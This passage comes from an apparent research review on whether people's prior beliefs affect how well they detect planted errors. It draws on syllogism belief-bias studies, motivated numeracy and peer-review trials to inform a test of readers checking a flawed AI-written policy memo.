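
The second study concerned extrasensory perception. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), describes how Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each scientist evaluated an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image telepathically to another who is cut off from ordinary sights and sounds. Koehler varied whether the experiment had worked and whether its methods were good or bad. The methods differed, for example, in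 how the experimenters randomised, how they separated sender and receiver, and whether the judges knew the correct image. Both camps preferred reports that supported their own view, the sceptics perhaps slightly more (p < 0.10).

Koehler also found, in both studies, that agreement affected general judgements of quality more than specific analytical ones. A scientist's prior beliefs can influence her overall opinion of a report more easily than her judgement of whether one particular procedure was adequate. Whether the memo's revenue sum is right is a very specific question, so supporters and opponents may differ much less in how often they detect an error like that than in how highly they rate the memo.

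But a scientist answering a questionnaire item about randomisation knows where to look, whereas nobody tells the official to look at the revenue figure. Koehler's finding is therefore good evidence that a prior has less effect on whether people recognise a specific fault once something has drawn their attention to it, but much weaker evidence about whether they will look for the fault unprompted.

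Expertise does not seem to remove the influence of prior beliefs either. In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) report that prior beliefs swayed psychological scientists (graduate students and faculty) more than they swayed undergraduates, even though only the scientists could tell when an experiment's results were weak.

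### Arguments written to be bad

Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, compared how much belief and argument quality influence people's ratings of arguments. Participants said how far they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated the quality of an argument for each. The good arguments offered relevant statistics or causes. In the first two experiments, the bad ones argued in a circle or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

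On average, people rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their beliefs affected the ratings more. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, a news report on the research, puts the effect of belief at roughly three times the effect of quality. The researchers' abstract doesn't give that figure and is more cautious, stating that the largest effect of belief exceeded the largest effect of quality and that belief matters at least as much as quality.

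A ratio like this partly reflects the choice of materials. Beliefs could range from "extremely false" to "extremely true", but the difference in quality depended on how bad the researchers made their bad arguments. If they had written worse ones, quality would probably have had a larger effect. So we shouldn't assume that the ratio of three also holds for planted errors, which an experimenter can make as subtle or as obvious as she likes.

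The third experiment comes closer to a planted-error test. Some of its arguments contradicted themselves, with part of the evidence supporting the claim and part opposing it. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics. Because the evidence was almost identical, this difference is hard to explain by one version being better argued. Participants also rated these arguments above the appeals to authority, which surprised the researchers because the inconsistent arguments made little sense on a careful reading. Many participants may have missed the contradiction, but they could also have noticed it and still preferred some relevant evidence to none.

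There is little replication evidence for this work. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one successful replication, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024). That paper comes from the same team and uses the same three kinds of argument as the third experiment, so it is not clearly an independent check.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) converted ratings into a strong-or-weak verdict and applied signal detection theory. Unexpectedly, people's ability to tell good arguments from bad increased with the strength of their beliefs. The researchers warn that this may reflect the assumptions built into the analysis. Even if it does, someone can rate all the arguments on her own side generously and still rank them correctly.

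### More criticism is not better detection

Of the Brown students who read that the death penalty puts innocent people at risk, those who disagreed raised about four objections and those who agreed raised about one. Edwards and Smith had not put a mistake in the argument, so we can't tell whether the students who agreed missed three faults. The extra objections could be correct, in which case disagreement made people more perceptive, or groundless, in which case it made them readier to complain. Taber and Lodge's hostile comments, and the extra seconds of reading in both sets of experiments, are ambiguous in the same way.

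Counting the negative comments in Koehler's study would have been a poor way to find out which scientists had spotted the problems. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, most of the written comments were negative, and the report with good methods did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the one with bad methods. The sceptics criticised the good report less than the bad one, but the parapsychologists were equally critical of both.

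Koehler knew which procedures he had made worse, so the comments could have supported a better measure. One could count how many readers of the bad report named the poor randomisation, and how many readers of the good report complained about randomisation anyway. Doing this separately for congenial and uncongenial reports would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each.

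## Reasoning tasks where the right answer is known

Koehler planted the faults in his reports, but two scientists could still reasonably disagree about how much a fault mattered. A problem in logic or arithmetic has one right answer, so psychologists can score every response as correct or incorrect. Several teams have given people such problems, varying whether they would find the conclusion believable or welcome. These studies are closer to a planted-error test than studies that ask people to rate the strength of arguments.

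### Belief bias in syllogisms

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Belief bias is the tendency to judge validity partly by whether the conclusion is believable. To measure it, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, wrote syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half were valid and half invalid, and half of each kind had a believable conclusion. Here, slightly reworded, is an invalid one that most people would believe:

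- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which establish only that cheap cigarettes are not addictive. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette. Reversing the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive" makes the argument valid but the conclusion much harder to believe.

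Students at Plymouth Polytechnic judged whether conclusions like these followed. Most of them read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words that resembled a current affairs article, and all were told to assume that everything in it was true. The table gives the percentage of conclusions they accepted.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
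|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Accepting an invalid argument counts as missing an error, so students in the first experiment caught 8% of the errors when they believed the conclusion and 92% when they didn't, a detection gap of 84 percentage points. The gaps in the other two experiments were 53 and 61 points. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

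One explanation is that people don't check arguments whose conclusions they believe. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this selective scrutiny. They contrast it with misinterpreted necessity, in which people do check, but fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. The gap in error detection would arise at inspection under selective scrutiny and at recognition under misinterpreted necessity.

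Evans and colleagues had some evidence on this, because they recorded 48 of the students thinking aloud. If selective scrutiny were the main cause, students should have ignored the premises much more often when they believed the conclusion. They mentioned only the conclusion on 43% of the believable problems and 38% of the unbelievable ones, a difference that Evans and colleagues thought too small to explain the result. Students who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted 54% of the invalid arguments they believed, compared with 73% among those who talked only about the conclusion. So checking probably helped, but people who checked still missed about half of these errors. (What people say aloud is an incomplete record of what they considered, and the better reasoners may simply have been the ones who started from the premises.)

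### Syllogisms about politics

These experiments can't show two groups missing opposite errors, because everyone agrees about cigarettes and such a test needs conclusions that divide people. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, ran three studies with arguments about topics such as abortion, taxes and capital punishment. In one argument, Judge Wilson believes that people may end the life of a living thing if it isn't a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and she concludes that nobody may end the life of a fetus. This is invalid because her rule permits ending the life of things that aren't persons but doesn't forbid ending the life of a person.

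UnHerd (2019), a news and opinion site, reports that in one of the studies, conservatives spotted about 80% of the unsound arguments with liberal conclusions and 60% of those with conservative conclusions, and that liberals did almost exactly the reverse. The effect was smaller in the other two studies.

The second and third studies used conversational language, like the Judge Wilson example, and people found these arguments very hard. They judged 53% correctly in the second study, even after a short training session with feedback, and 56% in the third, which used a nationally representative sample. In both, more conservative participants were more likely to miss errors in conservative arguments, but ideology had no detectable effect on catching errors in liberal ones. Gampa and colleagues warn against concluding that one side is more biased. In the national sample, conservatives strongly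 preferred the conservative conclusions, whereas liberals only mildly preferred the liberal ones, so liberals had less reason to be biased. *When political ideology undermines logical reasoning*, Gampa's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that the two sides did equally well on arguments with no political content.

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, used syllogisms whose premises were linked by made-up words, so that nobody could judge the premises by what they knew. In one invalid example, all threats to tradition are "pavs" and all pavs are same-sex marriages, so all same-sex marriages are threats to tradition. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there could be same-sex marriages that are not pavs. They asked people about their politics in one session and gave them the syllogisms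 some days later. The table gives results from their third study, of 439 Americans. A hit is marking an invalid argument as incorrect, and a false alarm is marking a valid one as incorrect.

| Participants and conclusions | Hit rate, congenial | Hit rate, uncongenial | False alarm rate, congenial | False alarm rate, uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal (43 people), political | 40% | 52% | 13% | 26% |
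| Very conservative (39 people), political | 40% | 59% | 9% | 26% |
| Everyone (439 people), everyday facts | 40% | 67% | 8% | 26% |

The last row covers conclusions that everyone believes, such as that all steel hammers are hard, and conclusions that nobody believes, such as that all steel hammers are soft. Its gap of 27 points is larger than the 12 and 19 points for politics, even though people have no stake in how hard hammers are. Belief can evidently produce a detection gap without any wish to defend a view. Such a wish may still have affected the political arguments. People are surer that hammers are hard than they are about most political claims, so the two comparisons differ in strength of belief as well as in motive.

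Half of the participants could earn 10 cents for each correct verdict, which would nearly have doubled their pay. They averaged 16.3 correct out of 24, against 15.8 for the unpaid half, a difference that could easily be chance. The payment also had no measurable effect on the bias. Keller and colleagues also paid 95 German students, most of them environmentalists, who still caught 48% of the errors in arguments for environmentalist conclusions and 65% in arguments against them. Paying the two officials for each error they find may therefore help less than one would hope, because the extra effort it encourages can't help someone who doesn't know how to tell that an argument is invalid.

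In their third study, Keller and colleagues excluded 59 people who gave the same verdict on every conclusion. An official who approves every memo without reading it would be excluded for the same reason. He catches no errors, whether or not he agrees with a memo's conclusion, so he has no detection gap.

### Motivated numeracy

Numerical errors have received a similar treatment. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), 1,111 American adults saw a table of results from an invented experiment. One version was about a new skin cream:

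| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The correct answer is that they were more likely to get worse, since 75% of the 298 users got better, compared with 84% of the 128 non-users. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 users got better, far more than the 75 users who got worse or the 107 non-users who got better, but there were also many more users than non-users.

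Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both quick comparisons give the wrong answer. In another version they swapped the column headings, which made the cream effective. Two further versions replaced the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the rash with crime. The correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban in one of these versions, and more likely to rise in the other.

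Overall, 59% of people answered incorrectly. In the skin cream problem, people who scored well on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers and a disposition to use them carefully) did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. In the handgun ban problem, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this difference at 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for those who got seven right.

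"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" proposes that people stop at the first answer if they like it. If they dislike it, they look again, but only numerate people are likely to work out the percentages. The paper therefore calls the effect motivated numeracy.

The result doesn't require numerate people to be more biased. Suppose everyone takes a second look at 50% of the tables when the first answer suits them and 80% when it doesn't. If a person who looks again finds the right answer 30% of the time, the gap in correct answers between the two kinds of table is 9 points. If she finds it 90% of the time, the gap is 27 points. Both people are equally selective about when to look again, but the more skilled one has a larger gap because she finds the right answer more often when she does. She also gets more answers right on both kinds of table.

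Later studies have supported the political gap better than the claim that numeracy widens it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration policy instead of guns. People again did better when the right answer suited their outlook, but the gap was no larger among the highly numerate. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study, also failed to reproduce the original finding. Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2018) used the same task in Sweden, with a table about immigration and crime, and found that numeracy protected people against the bias. For syllogisms, *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (2020) reports that people who were more inclined to question their first answer were no more biased than others.

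Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, said they had failed to replicate motivated numeracy. A 2017 guest post on the site of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Even without that study, the evidence that numeracy widens the gap looks weak, so we have no good reason to expect the more numerate of two supporters to be the more partisan reader of the memo.

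### Sensitivity or criterion?

In the first experiment by Evans and colleagues, when students believed an argument's conclusion, they rejected 8% of the invalid arguments and 8% of the valid ones. Believing a conclusion seemed to leave them unable to tell good logic from bad. In the other two experiments they could tell the difference, but less well than when they didn't believe the conclusion. In the second, the rejection rates for invalid and valid arguments were 20 percentage points apart for believable conclusions and 49 points apart for unbelievable ones. Psychologists long took this pattern as evidence that belief affects how well people reason.

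Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argued that belief only affects how readily people accept a conclusion. In signal detection terms, it shifts the criterion but does not change sensitivity. They objected to subtracting one rejection rate from the other because moving the criterion changes the two rates by unequal amounts, so the difference can shrink even if people discriminate just as well. In the earlier table, for example, the reluctant supporters' hit and false alarm rates are 32 points apart, compared with 40 for the opponents, but the supporters' d′ is no lower.

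Dube and colleagues tested this by asking people how confident they were in each verdict. Researchers can use confidence ratings to plot how the hit rate rises with the false alarm rate as the criterion moves. If subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate were a fair measure of accuracy, the plot would be a straight line. They found curves, as signal detection theory predicts, and once they accounted for the curvature, belief had no effect on sensitivity.

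The difference in the 1983 results still remains when d′ replaces the subtraction. Calculated from the pooled rates, d′ in the three experiments is 0, 0.67 and 0.90 for believable conclusions and 1.31, 1.43 and 1.63 for unbelievable ones. But d′ assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in how strong they seem. If valid arguments varied about 1.6 to 2 times as much as invalid ones, a shift in criterion alone could account for all the figures.

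Klauer and Kellen (2011) replied to Dube and colleagues that a rival model can also produce the curves, depending on how people use a confidence scale, so the curves don't settle the matter. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT Model of Belief Bias*, found that believability did affect sensitivity for complex syllogisms but not simple ones. The effect disappeared when people had to answer quickly, and among people with lower cognitive ability. That would make sense if some people reason harder about unbelievable conclusions, but only when they have the time and ability.

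Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) then reanalysed 22 studies with confidence ratings in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. They found no general effect of believability on sensitivity, but confirmed that believability can affect sensitivity in some people. They also found no consistent sign that valid and invalid arguments vary by different amounts. This makes d′ more trustworthy and the unequal-variation explanation of the 1983 figures less plausible. The 1983 figures come from small groups who saw one or two problems of each kind, so they shouldn't outweigh 22 later studies.

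The political syllogisms also mostly suggest a shift in the criterion. The rates in the table above give very liberal participants in Keller and colleagues' third study a d′ of 0.87 for congenial arguments and 0.69 for uncongenial ones, and very conservative participants 1.09 and 0.87. If anything, both groups discriminated slightly better with congenial arguments, but their criterion for objecting to them was higher, by 0.39 for the liberals and 0.59 for the conservatives. Gampa and colleagues' first study is consistent with this. Ideology changed the odds that people called an argument sound by about the same amount whether or not it was sound.

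This matches the earlier results on political headlines and statements, but it is more surprising here because people still rely on their beliefs even though a syllogism contains everything needed to find the error.

As with the supporters who skipped passages, a higher criterion here doesn't necessarily mean that anyone kept quiet about an error. Suppose a woman works through half of the problems carefully, rejecting 70% of the invalid arguments and 20% of the valid ones. In the other half, she accepts every argument whose conclusion she agrees with and rejects the rest. Overall, she rejects 35% of invalid and 10% of valid congenial arguments, and 85% of invalid and 60% of valid uncongenial ones. Her d′ is similar for both kinds (0.90 and 0.78), but her criterion is far higher for congenial arguments. She reports every error she recognises, and all of the bias comes from the problems she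 doesn't think through.

### Finding an error that nobody has pointed to

People in these experiments know which inference to judge and must give a verdict, but a reader of AI advice has to choose which of many sentences to check and can finish without objecting to anything. If supporters of a congestion charge check less of the memo than opponents do, that difference would add to any belief bias in the passages they do check.

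But the verdict format also inflates the gap. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can mark the argument invalid without seeing the flaw, and the experimenter will record a hit. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, students rejected 94% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but they also rejected 47% of the valid ones, so many of the correct rejections probably had little to do with logic. If an opponent of the charge has to say what is wrong with the memo, he can't score a hit just by disliking it. He has to notice that the revenue should be €50 million.

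It is unclear how much the surrounding text matters. In their second experiment, Evans and colleagues gave one group only the premises, without the passage. That group accepted 44% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while the three groups who read the passages accepted 63% to 75%. Prose may help to hide errors, as it might in a memo, but with 16 students in each group the difference was not statistically significant. These experiments also did not present the arguments as AI advice, so trust in an AI system could make the gap larger or smaller.

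The kind of error may matter more. In syllogisms and in Kahan's tables, the flawed step leads straight to the claim that people believe or reject. The memo's logical error is similar, because "a charge here will cut traffic by a fifth" is close to what the officials disagree about. A supporter may accept it because it sounds right to her. But neither official is likely to have had a firm belief about whether 40,000 cars a day would bring in €50 million or €60 million. Belief bias should therefore produce a larger detection gap for the logical error than for the arithmetic error in the revenue figure.

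## Planted errors in manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

A reviewer for a scientific journal gets a whole manuscript and has to decide where to look, then write down what is wrong with it. This is much closer to the officials' work with their memo than judging a syllogism is. None of the reviewer trials described here involved AI advice, but they are the nearest human precedent for a test that does.

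### One made-up trial, two results

In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson, Brand and colleagues sent a manuscript about an invented clinical trial to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. The trial compared two ways of using antibiotics to prevent infection after surgery. All the supposed patients got a dose before a joint replacement or spine operation, and half were also assigned antibiotics for the next 24 hours (Science News, *Journal bias*).

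The researchers wrote a positive version of the report, in which one regimen led to fewer infections, and a no-difference version, in which neither did better. The two were otherwise identical, with the same five mistakes planted in the same places. Science News describes the mistakes as subtle enough to need careful reading by a trained reviewer. Apart from them, the trial was meant to look good. It had 3,308 patients at several institutions, so reviewers couldn't fairly blame the no-difference result on a small sample.

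The reviewers knew that a test manuscript might reach them during the year, and they could opt out. Nobody told them which manuscript it was or what the researchers were testing. Emerson and colleagues randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the manuscript's two versions, and 210 returned a review.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, on average, out of five | 0.41 | 0.85 |
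| Hit rate | 8% | 17% |
| Reviewers who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers of the no-difference version caught about twice as many errors as reviewers of the other version, although both groups missed most of them. They also scored the methods section lower, even though it was identical in both versions. This difference in scores resembles the biased assimilation that Lord and colleagues found among students. The difference in errors extends that finding, because these reviewers had to find the faults themselves.

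The second group may just have been more willing to object. A change in the criterion of about 0.44, with no change in sensitivity, would raise the hit rate from 8% to 17%. Keller and colleagues' study of political syllogisms found shifts of similar size, 0.39 and 0.59. If the second group was only more willing to object, it should also have made more groundless objections. For example, a false alarm rate of 2% on the positive version would become about 5% on the no-difference version.

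In an abstract for the 2009 Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, the team reported the recommendations separately for each journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the no-difference version. At *Clinical Orthopaedics*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that the bias was "variably present" and speculated that the journals' reputations might explain why the results differed, since many of the reviewers regularly worked for both.

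But the evidence that the journals differ is weak. Only one of the 55 reviewers of the positive version at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* advised against publishing it, so that journal's odds ratio of 20.4 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 161.7). The odds ratio for *Clinical Orthopaedics* is 3.4 (0.6 to 18.2). The p-value for the difference between the journals is about 0.19, so the bias could well be the same size at both.

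Studies of real submissions have not found the same preference. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008), a team that included one of the antibiotic trial's authors, found that *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted positive and nonpositive studies at similar rates. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* also reports no significant difference among submitted manuscripts, although its adjusted odds ratio of 1.30 in favour of positive results (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96) does not rule out a moderate preference. These results are compatible with the trial, because researchers may submit only their strongest no-difference studies and editors can overrule their reviewers. Acceptance rates also don't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

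### A positive result is not the same as a believed one

Emerson and colleagues varied what the trial found, not whether it agreed with what each reviewer already thought, so the positive version was not necessarily congenial to reviewers, nor the no-difference version uncongenial. Seth Leopold, the surgeon who presented the results, told Science News that doctors were still debating which antibiotic regimen to use. A reviewer who believed that one regimen was better may have welcomed the positive version, while one who thought the regimens worked equally well may have preferred the no-difference version.

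Agreement can explain the result only if most of the reviewers expected the same regimen to do better. If they had been evenly split, random assignment would have put about as many from each side in both groups, and even strong effects of agreement on detection would have cancelled out between the two versions.

We can work out roughly how many. Let p be the share of reviewers who expected a difference between the regimens. Suppose that everyone else expected none, and that both camps have the same hit rate on manuscripts they agree with and the same hit rate on manuscripts they don't. Then

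difference between the versions = (2p − 1) × detection gap

The difference between the versions is 8.8 percentage points (17.0% minus 8.2%). Under these assumptions, the hit rates on congenial and uncongenial manuscripts must add up to 25.2%, the same total as for the two versions. The detection gap can therefore be at most 25.2 points, and only if reviewers caught no errors in manuscripts they agreed with. With that maximum, the formula gives a p of 67%, so at least two thirds of the reviewers would have had to expect a difference for agreement to explain the whole result. If 80% did, the detection gap would be about 15 points, with hit rates of 20% and 5%.

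Two thirds is conceivable, but high for a question that doctors were still debating. A simpler possibility is that reviewers found the no-difference result unusual. *Bias towards publishing positive results in orthopedic and general surgery* found that 91% of original papers in twelve journals between 2000 and 2006 reported significant findings. Someone used to reading such papers might check one that found no difference more carefully, whatever they thought about antibiotics. Similarly, if a memo concluded that a congestion charge would make no difference to the city, both officials might check it more closely than a memo for or against the charge.

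Reviewers may also have expected more flaws behind a no-difference result because sloppy measurement can hide a real difference between treatments. The Bayesian official similarly expects more flaws in analyses she disagrees with. But Leopold said that even if reviewers thought the no-difference paper was too dull to publish, this shouldn't have affected how they graded its methods.

Reviewers can also favour a manuscript for reasons unrelated to its result. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about a study in which Scandinavian reviewers read a paper either in English or in their own language. Those who read it in English rated it stronger and missed more of the errors that Riis had planted. English may have made the paper seem more important, or errors may be harder to see in a foreign language, but neither explanation depends on reviewers agreeing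 with the paper.

A later trial at *Clinical Orthopaedics* varied whether reviewers could see the authors' names. HealthDay (2016) reports that the fabricated manuscript contained five subtle errors and was presented as the work of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to accept it. The reputation of the system that wrote the memo would be the comparable influence for AI advice.

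### Mahoney's accidental error

An older study, Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), comes closer to testing the effect of agreement. Mahoney chose 75 reviewers from the list of guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology. Critics of behaviourism at the time said that rewarding a child for an activity could make the child less interested in it once the rewards stopped, and behaviourists almost uniformly denied this.

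Mahoney wrote a report of a fictitious experiment in which preschool children won toy prizes for solving puzzles. In one version, the rewarded children were the most interested in the puzzles afterwards, which supported the behaviourists' view. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data for the rewarded children and a comparison group, so the rewarded children were the least interested. Both versions therefore reported equally large effects, so a reviewer who preferred the first can't simply have been favouring clear findings over null ones, as was possible in the antibiotic trial.

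On a scale from 0 to 6, the reviewers gave the identical methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported their school and 2.4 when they didn't. One reader of the supportive version wrote, "I find little to criticize." A reader of the other version found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin".

Mahoney hadn't planned to measure error detection, but because of a typing mistake, the manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. A table in the results gave data for twelve children, the number Mahoney had intended. The problem was pointed out by 25% of the reviewers who read supportive results and 71% of those who read unwelcome results, a gap of 46 percentage points.

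Of the three other versions, one contained no results, and the other two had ambiguous results followed by a discussion that interpreted them for or against the behaviourists.

| Version | Noticed the error | Average recommendation (0 = lowest, 6 = highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Results that supported behaviourists | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3.2 |
| Results that contradicted them | 10 of 14 (71%) | 1.8 |
| No results | 5 of 14 (36%) | 3.4 |
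| Ambiguous results, supportive discussion | 7 of 13 (54%) | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, critical discussion | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1.4 |

The groups were tiny. Mahoney reports a statistically significant difference between the first two groups, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.047. If one more reader of the supportive results had mentioned the error, it would have been about 0.11.

In the ambiguous versions, by contrast, reviewers caught the error more often when the discussion took their side, though that difference could easily be chance. Across all four versions with results, 40% of reviewers noticed the error when the conclusion suited behaviourists and 50% when it didn't, a gap of 10 points instead of 46. Pooling the versions may be unfair to Mahoney, because the discussion had little apparent effect on how reviewers judged the ambiguous data. But anyone who quotes the 25%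 and 71% should also mention the other two figures.

Even so, the mistake was useful because anyone who tries to divide eight children into groups of three will see it. That makes it hard to explain the gap by behaviourists' greater knowledge of the faults in their opponents' work. The number of children also has no bearing on whether rewards spoil a child's interest, so belief bias gives little reason to expect a gap here, just as it gave little reason to expect one for the revenue figure in the memo. If the 46-point gap is real, the reviewers probably differed in how closely they read the procedure or in whether they reported what they noticed. A reviewer who agreed with the paper might have noticed the twelve children in the table, assumed that "eight" was a slip and left it for the copy editor.

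Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for rather than asking them, and he recruited only from the behaviourist side. Perhaps any reviewer would have found it odd that prizes put children off puzzles and would have read that version more carefully. Ruling this out would require reviewers from the opposing camp, who should catch more errors in the version behaviourists liked if beliefs affect detection. Koehler had two opposing camps, parapsychologists and sceptics, read the same reports, but his published comparisons concern ratings and comments more than which planted faults each camp named.

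### How many errors reviewers catch at all

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a much larger trial, which gives a baseline for how well reviewers detect errors when nobody varies the conclusion. The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, recruited 607 of its own reviewers to test whether training would help them. The researchers took three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. All the reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study.

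*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports how many of nine major errors reviewers found in each of three papers. They found an average of 2.58 (29%) in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 (30%) and 3.0 (33%) in the other two. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flawed way of deciding which patients get which treatment. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. In a much smaller test, with 16 completed reviews, 87.5% of reviewers spotted a wrong conclusion, but only about 31% noticed a problem with masking (hiding from people in the trial which treatment each patient receives).

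These figures are low for people who typically spent nearly two hours on a paper, but the reviewers' advice still had some value. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found only 2.13 major errors on average, yet 76% of them correctly recommended rejection. A reviewer needs to find only one or two serious flaws to turn a paper down. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 experiments on peer review and similarly concluded that it is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. An official who catches one error in three may also send the worst memos back, but the memos she approves will still contain the errors she missed.

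Training helped a little. One group of *BMJ* reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another received exercises to do at home. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors (33% of those planted) and the home-study group 3.14 (35%), compared with 2.13 (24%) for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months after the second, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how well people did at the start.

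Later reviews of the evidence also found little or no benefit from training. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training and found no effect on the overall quality of peer reviews.

The *BMJ* result also doesn't show what the training changed. Trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection (92% of the home-study group did so on the second paper), so they may have become more critical in general. Because everyone read the same papers with the same results, the trial can't show whether training closes the gap in error detection between welcome and unwelcome conclusions. Training might even widen it. If training had raised both detection rates in the antibiotic trial by 40%, they would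 have risen from 8% and 17% to about 11% and 24%, and the gap from 9 points to about 12.

### Reviewers who have decided to reject

Reviewers who advise against publication usually have to say why. Some may dislike a paper first and then look for faults, or mention small faults they would otherwise have let pass. In the *BMJ* trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. This could be because reviewers looked for faults to justify rejecting the paper, or because finding a serious flaw led them to reject it.

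This might account for the difference in the antibiotic trial, where about 20% of reviewers advised against publishing the no-difference version and under 3% advised against the positive one. If the version affected error detection only through the recommendation, reviewers who gave the same recommendation would have found the same number of errors, on average, in either version. To produce the averages of 0.85 errors for the no-difference version and 0.41 for the positive one, reviewers who advised against publication would have had to find an average of 2.9 of the five errors, and those who advised in favour only 0.3.

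A ratio of more than eight to one seems far too large. If reviewers who advised against publication had found twice as many errors as the others, the difference in recommendations would explain only about a sixth of the difference in errors found. Most of the difference in errors probably came from reviewers who recommended publication of both versions. Some of them may still have felt lukewarm about the no-difference paper and listed more faults for that reason, which wouldn't show in their recommendations.

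Mahoney's ambiguous versions help test whether reviewers listed faults mainly to justify a rejection. If they did, they should have mentioned the typing mistake most often when reviewing these versions, which received the worst recommendations. But only 41% of the 27 reviewers who read them mentioned it, compared with 71% of the 14 who read clearly unwelcome results and gave somewhat kinder recommendations. These groups are small, so the difference only hints that reviewers read more closely when the evidence is unwelcome than when they simply think the paper is bad.

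Deciding to reject can also make people report fewer errors. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of their reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. Similarly, an opponent of the congestion charge might spot the €60 million, decide that this is reason enough to send the memo back, and never reach the wrong date for London's scheme. A test with several errors in each memo could then understate the detection gap.

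## People judging AI output that may be wrong

The reviewers in these trials thought they were reading other researchers' work. But people who read AI advice know an AI wrote it, and their opinion of the AI can affect how many errors they catch, whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

No published study appears to have planted errors in AI advice and compared detection between readers who already agreed with its conclusion and those who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI systems, nearly all of which included wrong answers from the AI. But most were about topics like trivia, mazes and choosing a car, on which few people have a position to defend. The only one that tracked people's political opinions, a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, introduced no errors.

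In some of the available experiments, the AI agrees with some people and not with others, but nobody has to find a mistake in its advice. In the others, the AI makes known mistakes, but on subjects where hardly anyone has taken a side.

### News items with an AI verdict

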